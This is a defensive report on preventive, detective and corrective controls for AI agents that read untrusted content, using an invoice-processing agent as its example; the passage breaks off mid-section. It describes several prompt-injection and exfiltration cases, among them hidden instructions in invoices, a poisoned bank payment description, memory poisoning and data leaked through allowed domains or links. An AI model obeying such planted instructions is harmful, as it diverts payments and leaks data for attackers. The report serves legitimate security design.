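# Preventive, detective and corrective controls for AI agents that read untrusted content

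## Agents, untrusted content and governance controls

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, data and memory that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software, sort email, answer customers and process paperwork. Much of what these agents read comes from people outside the company, some of whom insert instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them. Auditors and security engineers manage such risks with three types of controls: preventive controls stop incidents, detective controls reveal them and corrective controls repair the damage.

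Suppose a company's finance department runs an accounts assistant, an agent that reads supplier emails and invoices, looks up supplier records and purchase orders, changes suppliers' bank details and schedules payments. This is a realistic job, since COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a committee of American accounting and audit bodies, gives matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as an example of what companies automate with generative AI. An invoice arrives with an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with those of someone else's account. If the assistant complies, the supplier's next payment will go to that account.

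### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent surrounds the model with other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists the other parts as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request for another program to do something such as send an email or change a record. The surrounding software then carries out the request.

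*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final message for the user. After a tool call, the software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its Claude agents, and GitHub's *The agent loop* documents it for Copilot.

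On an ordinary morning the accounts assistant would go round the loop like this:

1. A clerk gives it a goal: process today's supplier invoices.
2. The software puts the goal into the context, meaning all the text that the model reads before each reply. The context also holds the company's standing instructions and a description of every available tool.
3. The model requests the oldest unread email. The software fetches it and adds the message and the attached invoice to the context.
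4. The model requests the supplier's record and the matching purchase order, and both join the context.
5. The amounts agree, so the model requests a payment on the due date. The payment system returns a confirmation.
6. The cycle repeats for the next email. When none remain, the model writes a short closing message to the clerk.

Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Standing instructions, tool definitions, tool requests and tool results all accumulate, according to Anthropic, and GitHub's product sends the model the whole history on every call. A sentence from the first invoice is therefore still in the context when the model schedules the payment for the tenth. When a long session fills the available space, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, if a clerk types "leave bank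 details alone today" at nine o'clock, that instruction may no longer be in the context at noon.

### Where untrusted input comes in

Untrusted input is any content the agent reads whose author has no authority to instruct it. Even an honest author may lack that authority. For example, a long-standing supplier can ask for a change of bank details, but only the finance department can order one. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises treating web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile, and places tool outputs outside the system's trusted core. Emails from a familiar sender can also be hostile, since an attacker who takes over a genuine account can send instructions through what looks like a legitimate channel.

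For the accounts assistant, the routes look like this:

| Route | What the assistant reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A message about an overdue invoice | Anyone with the department's address |
| Web page | A supplier's contact page | Whoever controls the site |
| File | The invoice attached to an email | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Tool output | The notes field of a supplier record | Anyone whose words the record has stored |
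| Tool description | The text explaining what a currency converter does | The tool's developer |
| Another agent | A purchasing agent's message that a supplier has moved banks | The author of whatever that agent read |
| Stored memory | A note from last month about a supplier's preferred account | The author of whatever the assistant read before saving the note |

Invoice fraud by email works on people too. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails that impersonated chief executives and tried to get accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000, with a fabricated invoice to add credibility. Some attackers now target AI assistants as well as staff. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both. Later that month, Sublime Security, an email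 security company, described an invoice fraud campaign with hidden instructions for email agents. The recipients were typically financial controllers and the invoices came to around $88,000, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). A controller who opened the message saw an ordinary fraudulent invoice, while an agent reading it could also pick up the hidden instruction.

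Hidden text in an email often has a more modest purpose. Another Sublime Security report showed how an attacker had pasted a harmless newsletter into a scam email so that an AI filter would let it through. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found more ambitious attempts on websites, where concealed text was meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

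Tool output is the route for untrusted content that a company is most likely to overlook, because the data comes from its own systems. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant in a digital bank's app by sending two cents to a customer account, with instructions written in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records from the bank's own systems, including the sender's instructions. A supplier record with a free-text notes field has the same weakness.

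Models rely on tool descriptions when they pick a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a connected tool can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model. Errors also spread through messages between agents when one agent accepts another's output without checking it.

By Dehghantanha's classification, an instruction that reaches an agent's writable memory persists beyond the session, unlike one in an ordinary prompt. A false note about a supplier's bank account could therefore remain in memory after the email it came from is gone. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

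### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the content's author. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the indirect version: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. Here they are the clerk, the accounts assistant and the invoice's author, who never logs in to anything.

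The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV ordering the model to approve him for interview. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) set out the indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in content the model will read, and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's chat service.

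Security engineers named the underlying mistake long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's short 1988 account of an incident at a computer time-sharing company. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

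Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. The accounts assistant has much the same problem. It has the finance department's authority to change supplier records, and it reads requests from people without that authority. The records system receives the same tool call whether the clerk or the invoice prompted it.

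The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario involving a purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

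### Why acting changes the risk

A chatbot that summarises the fraudulent invoice might mislead the reader, but it can't move money. According to Anthropic's documentation, a model without tools can only respond with text. In their attack on the Bunq assistant, Vissers and Van hamme got it to deliver a convincing phishing message, but the customer would still have had to fall for it. If an agent can change the bank details and schedule the payment itself, the attacker no longer needs to fool a person.

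This widens the range of possible harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injected text on the web, notes that when the reader is an agent, hostile content can trigger unintended actions or expose sensitive information as well as bias an answer. David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the accounts assistant, that means imagining that the invoice's author has access to the supplier file and the payment screen. Most injected text won't achieve anything like this. The exercise estimates how bad a successful attack would be, not how likely it is, and gives a company a reason to examine closely which tools it connects.

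An agent's actions are also easy to miss if you read only the conversation. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls make along the way, as well as its closing message. An agent can truthfully report "Twelve invoices processed" without mentioning that it also changed a supplier's account number. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests built on working agent applications, therefore judges an attack by the agent's actions and the state of the application, not by the agent's reply.

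### What counts as a governance control

ISO/IEC 27002:2022, the international standard on information security controls, defines a control as "a measure that modifies or maintains risk", as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This definition is too loose for an agent that can make payments. In a stricter sense, a governance control is a measure meant to reduce a stated risk, with a named owner and evidence that it works.

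For the accounts assistant, the stated risk might be that a payment goes to an account the supplier never authorised. The measure could be a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to any changed account. A member of staff would call the number already on file, because a fraudster may have supplied the one on the invoice. The head of accounts payable owns the measure. The evidence is a log of calls, which someone compares every month with the list of changed accounts to find any change with no matching call.

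COSO asks for an owner with both the authority to make changes and accountability for the outcome, and adds that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure." Here, capability includes knowing that prompt injection leaves a residual risk even when all controls are working. David C stresses that no product or appliance removes this risk. An owner who thinks the company has solved the problem by buying a filter will probably skip the phone calls.

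A written policy that nothing enforces does not meet this definition. The finance handbook may forbid the assistant to change bank details because of an email, but if the records system accepts the change anyway, the prohibition has no effect on the fraudulent invoice. ISMS.online, a compliance software company, explains a related distinction in the ISO standard between a security policy, which by itself can only maintain risk, and compliance with the policy, which can modify it. RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* (2026) similarly interprets the COSO guidance as requiring evidence rather than intent. The handbook is still useful because somebody has to decide what the records system should refuse.

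The opposite failure is a technical feature that nobody is responsible for. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer block particular tools or intercept a call before it runs. It also has a list of "allowed" tools. The name is misleading, because putting a tool on the list only exempts it from approval. Tools not on the list remain available, and other settings determine whether a call to them goes ahead. A developer who lists only the two lookup tools might well conclude that the accounts assistant can't change bank details, when under some settings it can. Nobody has a reason to test that configuration unless they are responsible for it.

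Even a measure with an owner can lapse if no one collects evidence that it still works. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing scenario, the company reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents later began to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, but the company never checked whether the original permissions still made sense.

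## What preventive, detective and corrective mean

A preventive control makes a specified event less likely. A detective control reveals that the event is happening or has happened, and a corrective control limits or repairs its effects. To protect its supplier file, the finance department could deny the accounts assistant permission to change bank details (preventive), compare the file each morning with the previous day's copy (detective), and restore the old account number whenever it finds a change that nobody ordered (corrective). The definitions are simple, but applying them to an agent is harder because an attack involves several events, and a control that acts too late to stop one event may still stop the next.

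### The control type in ISO/IEC 27002

ISO/IEC 27002:2022 describes 93 security controls, from staff screening to backups, and tags each one with values for five attributes. One attribute is control type, whose values are preventive, detective and corrective. Splunk, a software company, describes control type as a view of how a control modifies risk "with regard to the occurrence of an information security incident." According to *Specify, select and improve information security controls using attributes* (Hinson, 2025), the value reflects whether a control is most effective before, during or after an incident.

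The other attributes sort the same controls differently. One records whether a control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, for instance, and another records the field of work it belongs to. Companies can combine attributes to search the list. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27002*, an online guide to the standard, gives the example of looking for preventive controls that don't involve technology.

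A control can have several values of the same attribute. The standard tags threat intelligence, the work of collecting and analysing information about attackers, as preventive, detective and corrective. All three tags fit the finance department's case. If it learns that fraudsters have begun hiding instructions in invoices, it can tighten the assistant's permissions, search last month's invoices for similar text and find out which records such attacks usually alter. But a company might do only one of these things. Hinson points out that most familiar controls combine smaller ones. When a control has several tags, it therefore often makes sense to split it up before relying on the label.

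Assigning the tags also takes some judgement. ISO27001security considers some of them arbitrary, and notes that a card lock on a building's entrance could arguably belong to any of the standard's four themes (organisational, people, physical or technological).

Whether a control acts before or after an incident depends on what counts as the incident. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines an event as an occurrence that indicates a possible security breach or a failure of controls. An incident is one or more "related and identified" events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. A fraudulent invoice that reaches the assistant, a changed account number and a diverted payment can each harm the company, so the definition leaves open which of them a preventive control has to precede.

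### Origins in auditing

Accountants were using part of this scheme by the early 1970s. In *Computer Controls and Audit, Management Summary Edition* (1973), the accounting firm Touche Ross distinguished preventive controls from detective ones. It reasoned that nobody could keep every error out of a computer system, so companies also needed ways to deal with the errors that got in. The firm did not yet treat correction as a separate type of control. Instead, detective controls found errors, located their causes, helped staff correct them and showed where better prevention was possible.

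Ruder's *An Analysis of Computer Security Safeguards* (1978), a US government study, paired the same two ideas by examining safeguards for "detecting and preventing" deliberate misuse of computers. Touche Ross had credited three employees with most of the work on its manual, and they also wrote *Computer control & audit* (Mair, Wood and Davis, 1978). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside the organisations they examine, published the book.

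By 2005 the IIA was describing three types of control in its guide *Information technology controls*. Preventive controls stop errors, omissions or security incidents from occurring, for example by rejecting letters in a form field meant for numbers. Detective controls find the errors or incidents that "elude preventive controls", for example by picking out inactive accounts. Corrective controls fix problems after they are detected, from correcting a typing error to recovering from a disaster. In these definitions, each type deals with what the previous one left over.

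Textbooks such as eCampusOntario's *Enterprise IS Governance, Risk Management, and Controls* still teach the three types, but usage varies. *The Quaestor*, a newsletter written by auditors at the Rochester Institute of Technology, lists two main types, preventive and detective. GovCWiki's *Types of Internal Controls* lists three but replaces corrective with deterrent. Keeping correction separate is useful in practice for an agent that makes payments. A clerk who reads the supplier file every morning can discover a diverted payment, but getting the money back requires a contact at a bank and probably some luck.

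### Related classifications

The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Protect" roughly matches preventive controls, "detect" matches detective controls, and "respond" and "recover" both fall under corrective controls. *Control functions*, a chapter of an online guide to risk analysis, similarly separates response controls, which deal with the problem, from recovery controls, which restore the earlier state. If someone tampers with the supplier file, suspending the assistant's access is response and restoring the old account number is recovery.

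"Govern" and "identify" have no counterpart among the three types. A list of every tool the accounts assistant can call belongs under "identify". The finance department needs the list to tell which tools need a control, but the list itself doesn't stop, reveal or repair anything. *Control functions* treats such work as support for decisions about controls. ISO/IEC 27002 uses every NIST function except "govern" as an attribute separate from the control type, so a company that follows the standard can use both schemes.

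Deterrent controls discourage an attacker from starting. The finance department could announce on its supplier page that it checks every change of bank details by phone and reports fraud to the police. This might deter the person writing the fraudulent invoice, but it wouldn't change how the assistant behaves. Hinson observes that only a few controls reduce threats in this way, while most reduce vulnerabilities. A deterrent is also a preventive control if the event to be prevented is somebody sending the invoice.

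Directive controls tell people what to do, usually through policies and procedures. *Control functions* points out that they mostly affect an organisation's own workforce, and the finance handbook is a typical example. An agent's standing instructions are similar. "Never change bank details because of an email" is a directive that the company hopes will also be preventive. It is preventive only if the model follows it when its context also contains an instruction to do the opposite.

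"Compensating" is the most confusing of these terms because sources use it for different things. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines them as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in NIST's standard set and that give equivalent or comparable protection. The payment card industry has used the term in a similar sense since December 2004. In that industry, according to TechTarget's *compensating control (alternative control)*, a compensating control satisfies a security requirement that is too difficult or impractical to meet at present. For example, if the records system cannot require a second person's approval for new bank details, phoning the supplier before the first payment could be the compensating control.

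Other writers use "compensating" for a control that limits the damage from an incident still in progress, such as shutting down a system on discovering malicious software. In this report, that is a corrective control. An auditor who asks a company for its compensating controls might therefore hear about the phone calls or the emergency shutdown, and should ask which meaning the company is using. A separate term, "compensating action", means a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, such as recovering a payment.

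### Four events in one attack

A control's label is incomplete until someone names the reference event, the event relative to which the control counts as preventive, detective or corrective. The argument for this starts from the definitions, all of which describe a control by its relation to an event. To prevent is to prevent something. The next step is that an attack on an agent contains several events that could fill this role. In the accounts example there are at least four:

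- **E1:** Hostile text enters the context. The assistant opens the invoice with the instruction to replace the supplier's bank details.
- **E2:** The model issues the tool call. It requests a change to the supplier's account number.
- **E3:** The call executes. The records system replaces the number.
- **E4:** Money leaves. The company pays a genuine bill, and the payment goes to the attacker's account.

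Many controls act between two of these events. The phone call to the supplier comes after the record has changed (E3) and before E4. It is preventive relative to E4, because a supplier who denies having changed banks will stop the payment. It is detective relative to E3, because it reveals that the change was fraudulent. If one auditor classifies the call as preventive and another as detective, they may agree on every fact about it but have different events in mind.

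Published definitions refer to different events. The IIA's guide refers to errors, omissions and incidents, while *Control functions* refers to a "threat event". The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) Standard V1.0* (2025) organises detection and response around a "loss event". Packt's *Audit planning*, a study guide for an auditing exam, says corrective controls allow a risk or deficiency to be corrected before a loss occurs. By that definition, restoring the account number between E3 and E4 is corrective, but recovering the money after E4 is not, because the loss has already happened. Under the IIA's definition, both would be corrective.

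People can use these labels without naming an event when only one event matters. A door lock, for example, is understood to be preventive relative to burglary. If a company kept things equally simple for its agent by always using E4, because it cares most about the loss of money, the injection filter, the approval step and the phone call would all be preventive. The label would then no longer show whether anything protects the supplier file itself, and a false record can do harm besides diverting a payment. "Preventive relative to E3" is clumsier than "preventive", but it makes clear what the control is for.

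### Hard cases

Five common controls show how much depends on the reference event. The table assumes that each control works as intended.

| Control | E1: text enters | E2: model requests | E3: call executes | E4: money leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter that removes hostile text before the model reads it | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive |
| Human approval of every change to bank details | Corrective | Detective and corrective | Preventive | Preventive |
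| Sandbox with a copy of the supplier file | Corrective | Corrective | Corrective | Preventive |
| Log of tool calls that a clerk reads in the evening | None | Detective | Detective | None |
| Stop switch, used after the change but before the assistant schedules a payment | Corrective | Corrective | Corrective | Preventive |

All of these except the log interrupt the attack. A control that interrupts a sequence of events is corrective for the events before the interruption, because it limits their effects, and preventive for the events after it.

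**The injection filter** is a program that looks for instructions hidden in incoming content. It is preventive relative to E1 if it sits between the inbox and the model, although engineers often call it a detector because it has to detect hostile text in order to remove it. If a company runs the same program on text that the model has already received, the filter is detective relative to E1, and it prevents E2 only if an alert also halts the assistant. To classify a filter, you therefore need to know what it looks for, where it sits and what happens when it finds something.

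**Human approval** comes between E2 and E3. The software holds the tool call while a clerk reviews the proposed change and accepts or refuses it. RIT's auditors give an authorised signature on an invoice payment form as an example of a preventive control. Approval is usually classified the same way, which is correct relative to E3 and E4. But by the time the clerk sees the request, the hostile text has already led the model to make it. A refusal leaves that text in the context, where it could prompt another attempt a minute later. A company that relies on approval to protect against prompt injection may overlook this because it is thinking only of the later events.

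**A sandbox** is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting the systems outside. Here, the assistant changes a copy of the supplier file while the payment system continues to use the original. A control's type depends on when it takes effect, not when it was installed. The sandbox is therefore corrective relative to E3, because the fraudulent call executes and the sandbox limits what it can change. People usually call sandboxes preventive because engineers build them in advance. The sandbox would be preventive if E3 were defined as a change to the live record, and either definition works if the company uses it consistently. Because the assistant's job is to update real records, something must eventually copy its changes into the original file, and the check at that point determines whether the attack succeeds.

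**An activity log** doesn't interrupt anything. It is detective relative to E2 and E3, but only if somebody reads it and understands it. The FAIR Institute's standard divides detection into visibility, monitoring and recognition. Here, the log makes the change visible, a clerk monitors the log, and the clerk must then recognise that this change, among perhaps forty legitimate ones, is wrong. A company that keeps a log but assigns nobody to read it has only visibility. The log in the table also covers only tool calls, not the invoice's text, so it can't reveal E1. The bank's records, not the log, show the money leaving. If the clerk spots the change and cancels the payment, the log has helped to prevent E4, but the cancellation is the preventive control.

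**A stop switch** lets a person halt the agent. Its classification depends on when someone uses it. If a clerk stops the assistant between E1 and E2, the switch prevents everything that would have followed. Stopping it after E3, as in the table, still prevents the payment because the assistant has not scheduled one yet. Ten minutes later, the payment system may already hold the instruction, in which case it will send the money on the due date even if the assistant is no longer running. The switch also doesn't restore the old account number. It depends on a detective control because people won't use it unless they have a reason to think something is wrong.

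### Deleting a poisoned memory

Suppose a fraudulent invoice in March causes no change of bank details but leads the assistant to save a note: "This supplier now uses the account ending 4471." In April the assistant reads the note while processing a genuine invoice from the same supplier. A clerk finds the note in May and deletes it.

Deleting the note is corrective relative to the March incident, because it removes one of that incident's effects. Each time the assistant loads the note, hostile text enters the context again, which is a new E1 that needs no new email or further effort from the attacker. Deletion is therefore also preventive relative to the next incident, because the note can no longer enter the context in June. Whether deletion counts as corrective or preventive depends on which month's E1 you mean. Deletion doesn't recover any payment that went to the false account in April,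 so a company that records the incident as corrected once the note is gone may have overlooked that money.

The IIA advises organisations to apply preventive and detective controls to corrective processes, because corrections are another opportunity for error, omission or falsification. Touche Ross warned in 1973 that errors were more likely in corrections than in original entries, and wanted checks on re-entered data to be at least as strict as those on the original data. Both points are especially relevant to bank details. A request to change them is often framed as a correction, and a clerk who repairs a tampered record by copying the number from the most recent invoice could restore the attacker's account number.

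### When the attack takes seconds

The strongest practical objection to the classification is that it dates from the age of paper forms and overnight processing, and is no use for agents that act in seconds. Suppose the assistant can send instant payments, and it opens the invoice, changes the account and pays the bill within ten seconds. The distinction between before, during and after then means little to the people involved, and the clerk who reads the log that evening learns only that the money has gone.

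The objection is right about people, but it doesn't apply to every control. The classification depends on the order of events, which is the same at any speed. Since the model doesn't carry out its own tool calls, a program can always check the request between E2 and E3. A policy gate is a program outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each tool call under fixed rules. It can refuse a change of bank details without waiting for a person, so it is preventive relative to E3 even if E2 happened only a few milliseconds earlier.

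The problem is also older than the objection suggests. Touche Ross noted in 1973 that computers had begun to set off chains of related transactions automatically, and that rules written into programs were replacing manual approval. The firm kept its two types of control but called for more sophistication in deciding where to apply them, and it listed verifying the initial authorisation of a chain among the main concerns. The comparison has limits, because those programs followed fixed logic that an auditor could examine in advance, whereas a model's response to an invoice is much harder to predict. This difference is a reason to place the check outside the model, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between prevention and detection.

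The speed of an attack does change how much each type of control can achieve. In the ten-second attack, a person reading logs cannot prevent E4, but they can still prevent a repeat with the next invoice. A company can also delay E4. If the payment system holds the first payment to any changed account for two days, the evening check becomes useful again without any change to the log, because it now comes before E4.

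Some harms leave no such interval. If the hostile instruction is to email the supplier list to a stranger, the harm happens when the call executes. Detection may help the company warn its suppliers, but it can't make the list secret again. For an attack like this, a company should put most of its effort into events before E3, because a good log and a quick response would be a poor substitute. The classification helps explain this priority, although it doesn't make it easier to carry out.

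### Finding missing types

The classification is most useful for finding gaps. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests using control types to check whether a company's controls are balanced, since a company may detect events well but prevent them poorly. The IIA recommends asking whether the detective controls are adequate to find what gets past the preventive ones, and whether the corrective controls are adequate to fix what the detective ones find.

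Suppose the finance department has an injection filter, restricted permissions, an approval step and a daily review of tool calls. None of these is corrective relative to E4. If a payment goes to the wrong account, nobody knows whom to call at the bank or who has the authority to call. None is detective relative to E1 either. If the filter misses an instruction and the model happens to ignore it, nobody will learn that the invoice was hostile, and the sender can keep trying different wordings. Someone who sorted the four controls into the three categories without naming an event would list the daily review as detective and probably miss the gap at E1.

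Counting controls of each type is a crude version of this exercise. Threat intelligence carries all three tags, so a company could cover every type just by subscribing to a fraud newsletter. Hinson cautions that balance is not necessarily a sensible goal, and that the analysis matters more than the totals. A company whose agent can leak secrets may have good reasons for an unbalanced set. More detailed guidance on using the attributes, ISO/IEC 27028, has been in preparation since 2021. According to ISO27001security, one aim in its design specification was to help organisations check that their plans tolerate control failures. This is a better test than balance because organisations have to work out what would happen if the filter or the approval step stopped working.

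### Strength, cost and reliability

The labels don't measure how well a control works. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file and asking the assistant to "be careful with bank details" are both preventive relative to E4, but few people would expect them to work equally well. ISO/IEC 27002 notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Hinson therefore proposes additional attributes, including a control's strength, the assurance that it works as intended, and its value over its lifetime.

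Reliability is easy to overlook because a control keeps its label even after it fails. Hinson warns that controls can fail silently and that an incident is often the first sign of trouble. If a software update stops the injection filter from reading PDF attachments, the list of controls will still show the filter as preventive, and PDF invoices will keep arriving unfiltered. The company can discover this only by testing the filter or being attacked.

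The FAIR Institute's *FAIR-CAM* compares relying on an inventory of controls to practising medicine with anatomy but no physiology. The institute's model tries to fill that gap by estimating how controls affect one another and how each changes the frequency and size of losses. This requires data that a company with a new agent may not have, but a rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. Touche Ross's rule was that no control should cost more than the consequences it exists to prevent or detect. If the phone calls cost the finance department $2,000 a year in staff time and a diverted payment would cost $50,000, the calls pay for themselves by stopping one such payment every 25 years. Having a second person repeat every call would double the cost, and would be worth it only if the first caller missed enough frauds.

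## Preventing harmful actions by limiting access and requiring approval

A company should expect that hostile text in an invoice will eventually fool the accounts assistant. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check the model's output before other software acts on it. Under that assumption, the controls that remain useful are those that act after hostile text has entered the context (E1). Most of them act between the model's request for an action (E2) and the action's execution (E3), and they don't need to recognise the hostile text.

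### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. The accounts assistant has to read the inbox, look up suppliers and schedule payments, but it may not need to change suppliers' bank details. Suppliers rarely switch banks, so a clerk could make those changes by hand. If the assistant has no tool for changing the supplier file, malicious instructions in an invoice can't make it do so.

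A company can enforce this with a tool allow list, which makes the surrounding software block any tool that isn't on it. The list should specify actions rather than services, because one connection to the supplier database might let the assistant read, edit, export and delete records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, warns that an update can add a write action to a read-only connection. OpenAI recommends keeping new actions switched off until the connection's owner has reviewed them.

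The assistant also needs its own identity. If it logs in as the clerk, it has all of the clerk's permissions, and the records don't show which of them made a change. In a narrower arrangement described by OpenAI, the system issues a token when the clerk starts a task. The token is a digital pass that ties the task to the clerk, the assistant and a permitted purpose. The assistant's software exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and one action. For example, the assistant might get permission to read a single supplier's record for ten minutes, after which a stolen copy of the credential would be useless. Dehghantanha lists overly broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks that spread between cloud services or run up bills.

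Task-specific credentials partly solve the problem with Hardy's compiler, which could not keep its own authority separate from the user's. With these credentials, each request carries the authority of a particular task. But they don't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task already has. If a clerk tells the assistant to pay today's invoices, the credentials for that task also let it pay a convincing forgery.

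Spending limits cap how much money an attacker can take. OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which here means inside the payment system. A rule there that blocks any payment above $5,000 without a second person's approval applies whether the request came from the model, a compromised tool or a script. The limit has to cover running totals too, or an attacker could collect $88,000 in eighteen payments, each under $5,000.

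Permissions also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. In their example, a company gives a customer support agent broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on, and the agent keeps relying on stored decisions as it calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission again at every request. For example, if the fraud team freezes a supplier's record at eleven, an assistant that got permission at nine should no longer be able to edit it.

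### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that no agent should combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct it to fetch the data and send it to them. Removing any one capability prevents the theft. Willison argues for avoiding the combination entirely because models can't reliably distinguish instructions by source, and because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through.

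The trifecta covers only data theft, and the fraudulent invoice doesn't require any data to leave the company. Suppose the assistant can read invoices and edit the supplier file but can't contact anyone outside. It passes Willison's test, yet it can still replace the account number the company will use for its next payment.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by adding changes of state, such as editing a record. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

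- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. It needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check. The two rules compare as follows for the accounts assistant:

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
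|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails the supplier list to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| The assistant changes a supplier's bank details | Missed | Covered |
| The assistant tells a clerk that a supplier has moved banks, and the clerk changes the details | Missed | Missed |
| The assistant pays the wrong supplier by mistake, with no attacker involved | Missed | Missed |

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address ordinary mistakes or misinformation in an agent's replies, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

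Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes but objected to a diagram that marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He argued that untrusted input can cause harm through any tool that changes something, even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to systems that don't matter, such as an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but a company must decide which systems are sensitive, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, the notes field of a supplier record may look unimportant, but it becomes sensitive if another agent reads it.

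The finance department could follow the rule by dropping any one property. If it dropped A, the assistant would read emails only from trusted suppliers, but an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. If it dropped B, the assistant would work only on test data and couldn't make payments. The practical choice is to restrict C by letting the assistant read everything and prepare changes, which a clerk must approve before they take effect.

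Meta also lets an agent regain a property by starting a new session with an empty context. This is safe only if the agent's memory carries over nothing hostile, such as a false note about a supplier's account.

### Limits on outbound traffic

Willison considers external communication the easiest of his three capabilities to remove. A company can block connections from the agent's computer to all but a few listed addresses. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a similar control called Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison (2026) notes that this restriction is deterministic, meaning that no AI model decides whether to let a request through, so hostile text can't influence that decision. Injected instructions can still enter the context in Lockdown Mode and distort an answer.

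A list of allowed addresses fails when an outsider can read what arrives at one of them. Willison has collected several examples. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could connect only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. The security company PromptArmor wrote an injection containing an attacker's access key, which made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Google's Antigravity coding tool allowed a site where anyone can create an address that records incoming requests. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. A stricter list would specify the account or recipient as well as the domain.

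An agent can also leak data through the web addresses it chooses to visit. Anthropic designed Claude's web tool so that the model couldn't make up an address containing stolen data, but the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the agent to navigate to the user's profile. The agent spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links, and Paul read them from the requests. Anthropic has since closed this route. The accounts assistant has a simpler one, because whoever receives a payment can read the text in its reference field. An agent that can pay strangers can therefore send them information, even if it has no email tool.

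### How a policy gate works

A policy gate, the program outside the model that decides whether each tool call may run, brings these limits together. For the accounts assistant, it could work like this:
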